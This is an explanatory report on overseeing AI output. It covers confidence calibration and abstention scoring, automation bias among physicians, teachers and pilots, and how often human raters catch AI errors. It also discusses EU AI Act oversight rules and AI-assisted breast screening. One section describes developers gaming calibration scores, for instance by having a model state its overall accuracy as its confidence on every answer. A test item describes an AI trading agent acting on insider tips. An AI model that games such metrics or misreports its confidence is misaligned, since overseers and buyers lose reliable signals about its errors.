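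The scoring rule offers some protection against excessive declining, because a model that declines every question scores only zero. Evaluators can also report the share of questions answered, test several thresholds, and make the model guess at the questions it declined. GPT-5-mini would have answered only about one in ten of those correctly, so it lost little by declining.

Another option is to have separate software, rather than the model, withhold any answer below a confidence cutoff. Moon found that this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when the confidence figures were adjusted using the test questions themselves. When Moon adjusted them on one set of questions and applied them to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A company using such a cutoff should therefore set it with graded cases from its own pilot.

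### Confidence trained to look good

Developers can also improve a calibration score without making confidence any more useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the simplest way, which is to have a model give its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides a less extreme example, in which GPT-4.1 was right in 53% of 554 cases but had an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53% and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, so the rescaled scores were no better at identifying errors.

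That rescaling was still worth doing, since a user who sees 53% is warned that the model is often wrong. But a vendor who reports only the lower ECE could imply that the model has become better at recognising its mistakes. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence, reports both ECE and AUROC for this reason. A buyer should also ask for both, measured on questions the developer did not use to adjust the confidence.

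### Choosing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a false figure for an elevator's weight limit. They propose stating the penalty openly and testing models across a range of penalties, even if each value is somewhat arbitrary.

Sometimes the exact penalty for a wrong answer hardly affects how models rank. On OpenAI's original figures, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty is less than about 4% of the credit for a right answer. In other cases, the penalty decides which model ranks higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, and that its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 would score higher than Mythos 5 if there were no penalty, and would fall further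 behind if the penalty were 9.

An organisation running a pilot can set the penalty better than a benchmark designer can, because it can estimate its own costs. If a right answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45 to fix, the penalty is 9 and the confidence threshold for answering is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. The estimate will be rough, but using accuracy alone amounts to assuming that wrong answers cost nothing.

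A score obtained when the prompt states a confidence threshold may not carry over to daily use, because users rarely state one. The pilot should therefore test the model with the instructions it will have in service. Graders will also need a rule for replies such as "I would guess 1987", which are neither firm answers nor refusals.

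## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

The harm from a language model's confident wrong answer depends on whether the reader spots the mistake. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, many physicians evidently missed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. The group that received advice with errors in half of its cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9%. It is disputed whether this difference is specific to AI, since wrong advice from a colleague might have had the same effect.

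### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's output, leads to two kinds of mistake. A physician makes an error of commission by following wrong output, such as treating a disease that the software wrongly suggested. A physician makes an error of omission by missing something, such as a drug interaction, because the software did not flag it.

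The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation and the detection of faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly test scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right.

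Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But they missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, about 14 times as many as the 0.18 that unaided students missed. They also followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

Skitka then tested some remedies in a second experiment. Adding another crew member made no difference, and neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error helped a little. Students who heard the explanation followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

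### The trial in Pakistan

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the physicians' trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice and the usual reference sources.

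The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the advice unmodified. For the other 22, they planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the six cases to see whether the physicians would catch them. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
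|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reported effect on reasoning is 14.0 points, although the two averages differ by only 11.6. The larger figure is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily end up with better diagnosticians. If the group with flawed advice would otherwise have outscored the other by 2.4 points, the errors must have lowered its average by 11.6 + 2.4 = 14.0 points. The raw gap is well inside the confidence interval, so the conclusion does not depend on the adjustment.

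According to the trial's listing on MedPath, a physician's top diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best one, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. A score of 76.1% is therefore the share of available points, and the share of diagnoses that were exactly right may have been lower.

Both outcomes average over all six cases, three of which had no planted errors in either group. If scores on those three were unaffected, the whole loss came from the other three, where the raw gap would have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected because they never saw the errors, the loss among those who consulted it would have been about 33 points (23 ÷ 0.7). These are rough estimates. A physician who noticed one error might also have stopped trusting good advice, in which case some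 of the loss came from the cases without planted errors. Separate scores for cases with and without planted errors would show how much.

Scores varied more with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points) than without it (19.7 points), as one would expect if the errors ruined some answers and left others unaffected.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. They might have done much worse, so the results don't show that the course was useless.

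### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. On this view, the physicians showed an ordinary human weakness, and calling it "automation bias" attributes to the machine an influence that nobody has demonstrated.

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) registered a trial in which both groups received advice they knew came from ChatGPT. The trial could therefore compare wrong AI advice only with correct AI advice, not with advice from another source or with no advice at all.

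| Compare wrong AI advice with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Correct AI advice | Harm from the wrong advice plus the loss of good advice |
| No advice | Whether physicians do worse than they would alone |
| The same wrong advice, credited to a person | Whether it matters that the source is an AI |

To test the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, researchers need a group of physicians who receive the same wrong advice but are told it came from a person. If that group did just as badly as the physicians who were told it came from a language model, the reply would be right.

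A group without advice would also show whether the wrong advice made physicians less accurate, which matters at least as much to a hospital. By the estimate above, physicians scored about 62% on the three cases with planted errors. If they would also have scored 62% on those cases without advice, the wrong advice did not make them any worse, and they only missed out on help that the other group received. If they would have scored 75% without it, the advice lowered their score by about 13 points. *Trust or Verify?* describes no such group, so either is possible.

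*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below the baseline. Sánchez's review describes an experiment in which researchers credited the same incorrect advice to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Radiologists in that experiment thought less of advice labelled as AI, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses worse.

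Skitka had found something similar in a written exercise. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They knew how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. They generally trusted the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to check it, rather than checked it and dismissed what they found. If this also holds for physicians, the ease of checking may matter more than whether the advice comes from a machine.

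Experience may protect some physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know. The physicians in Qazi's trial had AI training, which is different from years of practice.

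The reply is probably right that much of the effect is not specific to AI. A hospital will still want to know how many wrong recommendations its physicians accept, whatever the reason, but the reason affects the choice of remedy. Warnings about AI make sense if physicians trust advice more when it comes from a machine. If any wrong suggestion can mislead them, it would make more sense to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see the advice.

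### Teachers and a grade that was too harsh

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared wrong advice attributed to an AI system with the same advice attributed to a colleague, which Qazi's team did not do. They studied teachers instead of physicians. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong, because each exercise had either four right answers and deserved an 8, or one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teacher to grade the exercise.

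| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. The headline figure, a 22% larger error, uses an adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjustment enlarged the effect, as it did in the physicians' trial.

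For the generous grade, the label made no clear difference, and the small gap was in the opposite direction. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.63 points less error with the AI label to 0.41 points more, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh grades. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous grades, so an AI label evidently doesn't make people more deferential to every kind of mistake.

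Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.4 points away from the fair one, although they could work out the right answer by counting. Some of that distance may reflect their own marking habits, because no group graded the exercise without a suggestion. Even so, the AI label added much less error than appeared without it, which is broadly what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would predict.

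The proposed explanation is weaker than the main result. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers accepted the harsh grade because they saw the AI as competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

The label's effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological skills highly. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences between groups are tentative, but they don't support the assumption that people comfortable with technology make the best reviewers.

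### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time every physician's advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose.

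When physicians opened the advice, the nudge showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a confidence figure and a coloured light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

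Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be very small.

The "nudge" gave these physicians more than a reminder to check the advice. The word "Verify" on Skitka's displays appeared with every instruction, so it didn't help students identify which ones were wrong. The coloured light is a second opinion from three other AI ratings, so physicians may have done better because they had more information, not because they examined the advice more closely. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy reminder.

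The light may work less well on errors that a language model makes itself. Researchers wrote the planted errors, and a language model may easily recognise a mistake it would not have made. ChatGPT may rate its own wrong answers highly, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters. If the other two raters made the same mistake, the light would reassure the physician about a wrong diagnosis.

The nudge could slow physicians down or lead them to reject good advice. Syfrah (2026), a site that tracks clinical trials, lists the registered outcomes as the reasoning score and the score for the top diagnosis, neither of which measures time. Both scores also combine cases where the advice was flawed with cases where it was correct, so the 7.6 points are net of any points lost when a warning led physicians to reject correct advice.

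Such losses would matter far more in practice, where most advice is presumably correct. Let *g* be the average gain on cases with flawed advice and *l* the average loss on cases with correct advice. Half of the trial's cases were flawed, so

(*g* − *l*)/2 = 7.6, which gives *g* = 15.2 + *l*

If only 5% of advice were wrong, the net benefit would be

0.05*g* − 0.95*l* = 0.76 − 0.9*l*

If the nudge did not lower scores on correct cases, it would raise the average score by 0.76 points. A loss of about 0.84 points on each correct case would cancel that gain. A hospital might still want the nudge if the errors it prevents are dangerous, but it would need to know both the gain and the loss to decide.

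### When errors are rare and nobody is testing

In a planted-error trial, the researchers know every mistake in the AI's advice because they planted them, whereas most studies of routine work have no full list of the AI's mistakes. Because participants are randomly assigned, if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the errors must be the cause. Qazi's first trial is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can worsen trained physicians' diagnoses even when they are free to ignore it.

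How often wrong advice will mislead physicians at a hospital depends on how often the model is wrong, how often physicians consult it, and how often they follow it when it is wrong. A trial estimates only the last of these, under its own conditions. If 1% of advice were wrong and each error lowered the score by 23 points, as in the rough estimate above, the average score would fall by only 0.23 points. Nobody would notice that drop in a monthly report, although each affected patient might be seriously harmed.

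The share of errors that physicians follow would probably change as well. An alert participant who gets wrong advice in half of the cases has good reason to become suspicious after the first mistake, while someone who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has much less reason to check the next. Skitka's first experiment offers some support for this, because students who believed the aid was often wrong made fewer errors of both kinds. A trial with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how often physicians defer to wrong advice in daily work.

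Other differences could have the opposite effect. A physician with a real patient can repeat an examination, order another test or wait a day to see how symptoms develop, and can correct a mistaken first diagnosis later. In the trial, physicians had about 12 minutes for each written case and no patient to re-examine. They may also have been more careful than usual because researchers would score their answers, or less careful because no patient would suffer. It isn't possible to say in advance which of these influences is strongest.

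Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and looks less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to tell apart the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. These results count against wholesale copying, but an analysis of systematic differences across many notes could easily have missed a few cases in which a physician accepted a dangerous mistake.

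A hospital could better estimate how often physicians catch wrong advice by planting occasional errors during a pilot, in archived cases mixed into the normal workload so that no patient's care depends on the result. To estimate the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it would need roughly 96 planted errors. At one error in every 100 cases, staff would have to review 9,600 cases, compared with 192 if half contained errors. A rate of one in 20 would require 1,920 cases, which a large department might manage, but errors would then be more common than they may be in normal use.

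## Raters checking AI answers: how many errors they catch

The physicians and teachers in those trials faced errors that researchers had planted. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied errors that AI models had made. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Raters with AI help were about as accurate overall as raters without it, but did much worse on the questions the AI model got wrong.

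The questions come from eight datasets that resemble AI oversight tasks. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other questions tested facts or reasoning. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people have little to correct when a model is nearly perfect. Their results therefore apply to questions that were hard for models at the time.

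Three raters answered each question in each of three conditions, and the committee's answer was the most common of the three. In the first condition, the raters worked without AI. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

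### The same accuracy with fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues split the committees' accuracy in two:

- *q*₀ = questions the model gets wrong and the committee gets right ÷ all questions the model gets wrong
- *q*₁ = questions the model and the committee both get right ÷ all questions the model gets right

The first figure, *q*₀, is the catch rate. If the model's own accuracy is *a*, the committee's overall accuracy is

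(1 − *a*) × *q*₀ + *a* × *q*₁

Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly and Gemini about 63.4%. The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it.

| Comparison | *q*₀ | *q*₁ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: no help | 36.7% | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet: candidate answers | 20.6% | 83.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini: no help | 36.2% | 77.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini: subtasks | 21.8% | 89.3% | 64.5% |

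Sonnet got 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Committees without help answered 127 of those correctly, while committees with candidate answers got only 71 right, 56 fewer. On the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, the number of correct committee answers rose from 498 to 546, an increase of 48. Committees with candidate answers therefore got 8 fewer questions right in total, and their overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. With Gemini's subtasks, committees corrected 53 fewer errors but answered 73 more of the other questions correctly, so their accuracy rose by two points.

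That two-point rise is a real improvement if the committee's answer is final, but the committee has become worse at catching the model's mistakes. Among detailed plans for the household robot, committees without help judged 89.7% of the unsafe ones correctly, compared with 81.2% for those given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

Listing alternative answers did not help raters much when the model's top answer was wrong. In those cases, when raters picked a listed answer, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. The subtask method left raters little to do on questions about culture, because Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

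In one deception question, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips. The answer key counts this as honest because the agent disclosed them, and all three unaided raters agreed with the key. The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all chose "deceptive", though they apparently doubted that answer. Their confidence averaged 42%, compared with 67% for the unaided raters.

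### What a perfect chooser could gain

Committees without help were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect chooser, which always picked the correct answer if either had given one, would score 78.0%, which is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7%. On the questions held back for testing, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and Gemini would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one model and a human committee, because the two models more often made the same mistakes.

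AI help lowers this ceiling. Sonnet got 34.7% of questions wrong, and committees that saw candidate answers corrected only 20.6% of those errors, or 7.1% of all questions. Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the committee's would then reach 72.4% accuracy.

A real chooser has no answer key and must guess which source is right. Shi and colleagues tried three rules: taking the answer with the higher confidence, switching to the committee when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and predicting from both confidence figures which source was right. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results. Some combinations did better. For Sonnet and unaided committees, the best rule scored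 68.0% across all the test questions, one point more than Sonnet alone, but a perfect chooser would have scored 79.1%.

The main obstacle was that confidence only moderately separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.64 for agreement within the human committee. When only one side was right, it was slightly more often Sonnet, so switching to the committee without good reason introduced more errors than it corrected. Compared with taking the more confident answer, one rule sent 83 more questions to the committees, correcting 17 of Sonnet's errors and introducing 16 new ones. The corresponding rule for Gemini never chose the committee, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

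Confident mistakes were especially hard to find. Shi and colleagues asked the models each question five times and used agreement between the answers as one measure of confidence. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on that measure kept Sonnet's answer even though the committee's was right.

### Different raters and different advice

These comparisons do not establish that AI help caused the drop in catch rates. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some conditions also had few raters. Eleven people made all 1,920 unaided judgements on the robot tasks, about 175 each, while 43 made those with subtasks. If the eleven were unusually careful, part of the drop on unsafe plans would be due to the difference in raters rather than to AI help.

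"Model wrong" also refers to the answer the model gave when tested alone, which may differ from the advice raters saw. On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web when tested alone, but the assistant could not. Committees given candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower on that set than committees without help, and some of those given answers may have received bad advice on questions that count as "model right". On another question, which asked for a Danish film director, Gemini's own final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its subtasks, which led each of them to a different wrong name.

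The catch rates therefore do not measure how often people resist bad advice they are shown. The evidence that AI help weakened people's corrections is still fairly strong, because the drop appeared with both kinds of help and in individual raters as well as committees. The 11% and 16% figures also concern the candidates raters actually saw.

### Law students and court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that people reviewing court cases with AI help mostly did better than either people or the AI alone. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can issue a default judgment for the creditor, but it should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on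 each. The study examined 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% of the cases had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cited passages from the files, which students could open on the original page. Averaged over seven requirements, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students with the assistant 93.7%. Students with the assistant also took 25.9% less time per requirement than students alone. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant.

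Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but students without the assistant tended to get slightly more of those same items right, so some over-reliance appeared here too. It did less harm because the assistant was wrong only about 7% of the time. If students caught 60% of its errors, they would correct 44 of the 73 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. To reach 93.7% accuracy, they would also have to overturn about 34 of the 927 correct ones, for a net gain of 10 correct answers.

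Accuracy was high partly because defects were rare. Only 6 of 204 reviews involved a defective record of who had owned the debt. A student who approved every ownership record would have caught no defects but been right 97% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the assistant. Students found half of these defects with or without AI. The assistant did help them catch creditors asking for too much money, raising the share of these 18 cases they rejected from 61% to 94%.

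### Experts who disagreed with the AI

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI system's scores to test reviewers of teaching videos. Twelve reviewers with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

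The experts disagreed with the 26 planted errors in the analysis 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI scores that were close to correct. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, and caught undue praise more often (51%) than undue criticism (40%).

Noticing an error rarely led the experts to revise their scores. They changed 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. This is less of a concern because they had recorded their own scores before seeing the AI's. At least 79% of those scores stayed the same when the AI's score was wrong, including many from experts who had not objected to it. A reviewer who starts from the AI's score, however, would have to change it to correct an error.

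All 12 experts at first accepted the explanation in a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged the error. The study is small, and the correct scores were decided by one researcher who had seen the AI's comments.

### Why the catch rates differ

| | Safety questions | Court files | Teaching videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Committees of online raters | Individual law students | Individual experts |
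| AI output correct | 65% and 63% | About 93% | About 75%, by design |
| What counts as a catch | Right final answer | Right final decision | Stated disagreement |
| Errors caught | 21% and 22% | More than half | 44% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, the reviewer's ability and whether the reviewer can intervene effectively. Court files make many errors easy to detect. If the assistant gives the wrong date for a last payment, the student can open the cited page and read the right one. Reviewers judging whether a message is deceptive or which reply a user preferred have no such page to check.

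The law students also had 80 minutes of training on the exact requirements, and their assistant cited its evidence. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier fact-checking study in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Worledge and colleagues showed students both the evidence and the assistant's recommendations, so their study doesn't show how much each helped.

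### Estimating a catch rate in live use

An organisation using an AI system has no answer key for its daily work, so it must create one for a sample of cases. It can do this cheaply by planting errors, but the estimated catch rate depends on which errors it plants. Based on the teaching-video results, a test using only four-point errors would give a catch rate of 55%, and one using only two-point errors would give 29%. Dong and colleagues also left out errors that experts could not verify from the video, which probably raised the catch rate. Planted errors should be similar in type and size to mistakes the system has made.

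Blind second review measures the catch rate using errors the AI made in real cases. The organisation gives a random sample of finished cases to a second reviewer, who sees neither the AI's output nor the first reviewer's decision. Someone more senior settles any disagreement. The catch rate is the share of the AI's confirmed errors that the first reviewer corrected. The sample must include cases the first reviewer approved, because those contain the missed errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 errors, and a measured catch rate of 44% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 58%.

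Skipping the senior reviewer would distort the result. Suppose the first reviewer caught 22 of those 50 errors, and the second found all 50 but also wrongly marked 5% of the 950 correct outputs as errors. That would add about 48 false errors, most of which the first reviewer had rightly approved, and the apparent catch rate would fall from 44% to about 22%. Worledge and colleagues had three people label each court case and used the majority view, because any two of them agreed only 88% of the time on the hardest requirement.

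A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who tossed a coin would catch 50% of errors, more than the committees in Shi's study or the experts in Dong's, but would also reject half of the correct outputs. The blind sample provides both rates because it includes the AI's correct outputs and its errors. Checking only overturned cases would show how many of the reviewers' objections were justified, but not what share of correct outputs they rejected.

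An organisation can test whether seeing the AI's output changes the catch rate by having reviewers record their own answer first in some randomly chosen cases. It should use the same number of reviewers per case in both arrangements. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues had about seven unaided ratings per question, because they had included older data, but only about three aided ones. The larger unaided panels voted more accurately, which made AI help look worse than it was until the researchers removed the older ratings.

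### When errors become rare

The 44% and 10% figures from the teaching videos can show why a sensible reviewer might catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose something about an output makes the reviewer suspicious in 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If a quarter of outputs are wrong, as in that study, a suspicious output has a 59% chance of being wrong:

(0.25 × 0.44) ÷ (0.25 × 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.59

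If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the same calculation gives a 4% chance that a suspicious output is wrong. A reviewer who objects only when an error is more likely than not would object to every suspicious output in the first case and to none in the second. The catch rate would fall from 44% to zero, even though the reviewer was just as skilled and attentive. An organisation can prevent this by telling reviewers to investigate at a much lower level of suspicion when errors are dangerous, and by giving them time to deal with the extra false alarms.

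Raters' attention may also fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop looking closely at them. They argue that people lose the ability to engage with a system that rarely requires their input, and that heavy use of automation erodes the skills needed to step in. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure catch rates. The errors that remain in a better system may also be subtler, and the experts in Dong's study caught small errors less often than large ones.

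None of the three studies of reviewers varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how large these effects are. The rarity of errors is not the only cause of low catch rates, because Shi's committees caught only about a fifth of errors even when the models were wrong on more than a third of questions. An organisation could measure the effects by planting errors at different rates in different months and comparing the catch rates.

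### What EU law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since students in Skitka's flight experiments followed wrong instructions just as often when told to verify them. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require organisations to measure how many errors overseers catch.

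The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two people each independently caught 44% of false matches, together they would catch 69% (1 − 0.56²). The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

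Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

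## Breast screening with AI: missed cancers and reading workload

An organisation usually has to establish the correct answers itself to learn what its reviewers miss. In breast screening, many missed cancers become apparent over time because they cause symptoms before the next appointment. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used these delayed findings to test a system that replaces most second readings of mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists without it and did 44% fewer readings. The researchers then waited two years to count the cancers found after a clear result.

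### Opposite effects in an early British study

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is much older than current AI. In 2004 Taylor and colleagues published a test of one such program, the R2 ImageChecker, with 50 professional readers, 30 of them radiologists. Each reader examined the same 180 mammograms, including 60 from women with cancer, with and without the program's marks. On average, the program did not significantly change the share of cancers that readers caught or their false alarms.

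In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data. They used readings made without the program to measure each cancer's difficulty and each reader's ability. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's ability was the share of cancers they caught minus the share of healthy cases they wrongly recalled.

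| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the 44 weaker readers, unaided | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Caught by the 6 strongest readers, unaided | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Correctly marked by the program | 37 of 45 | 4 of 15 |

With the program, the weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). The strongest readers' detection rate for the harder cancers fell from 40% to about 26%, below the weaker readers' rate without the program. The program left most of the harder cancers unmarked, and some readers may have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance.

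These effects nearly disappear in the average because the small gain covers far more readings than the large loss. The gain covers 44 × 45 = 1,980 readings, or about 32 more cancers caught, and the loss covers 6 × 15 = 90 readings, or about 13 fewer. The net gain is 19 in 3,000 readings of cancers, or 0.6 points, not counting any change in the other 930 readings. Taylor's team had compared able and less able readers and found no difference. The pattern appeared only when Povyakalo's team also split the cancers by difficulty, much as *Gender Shades* had to combine sex with skin type.

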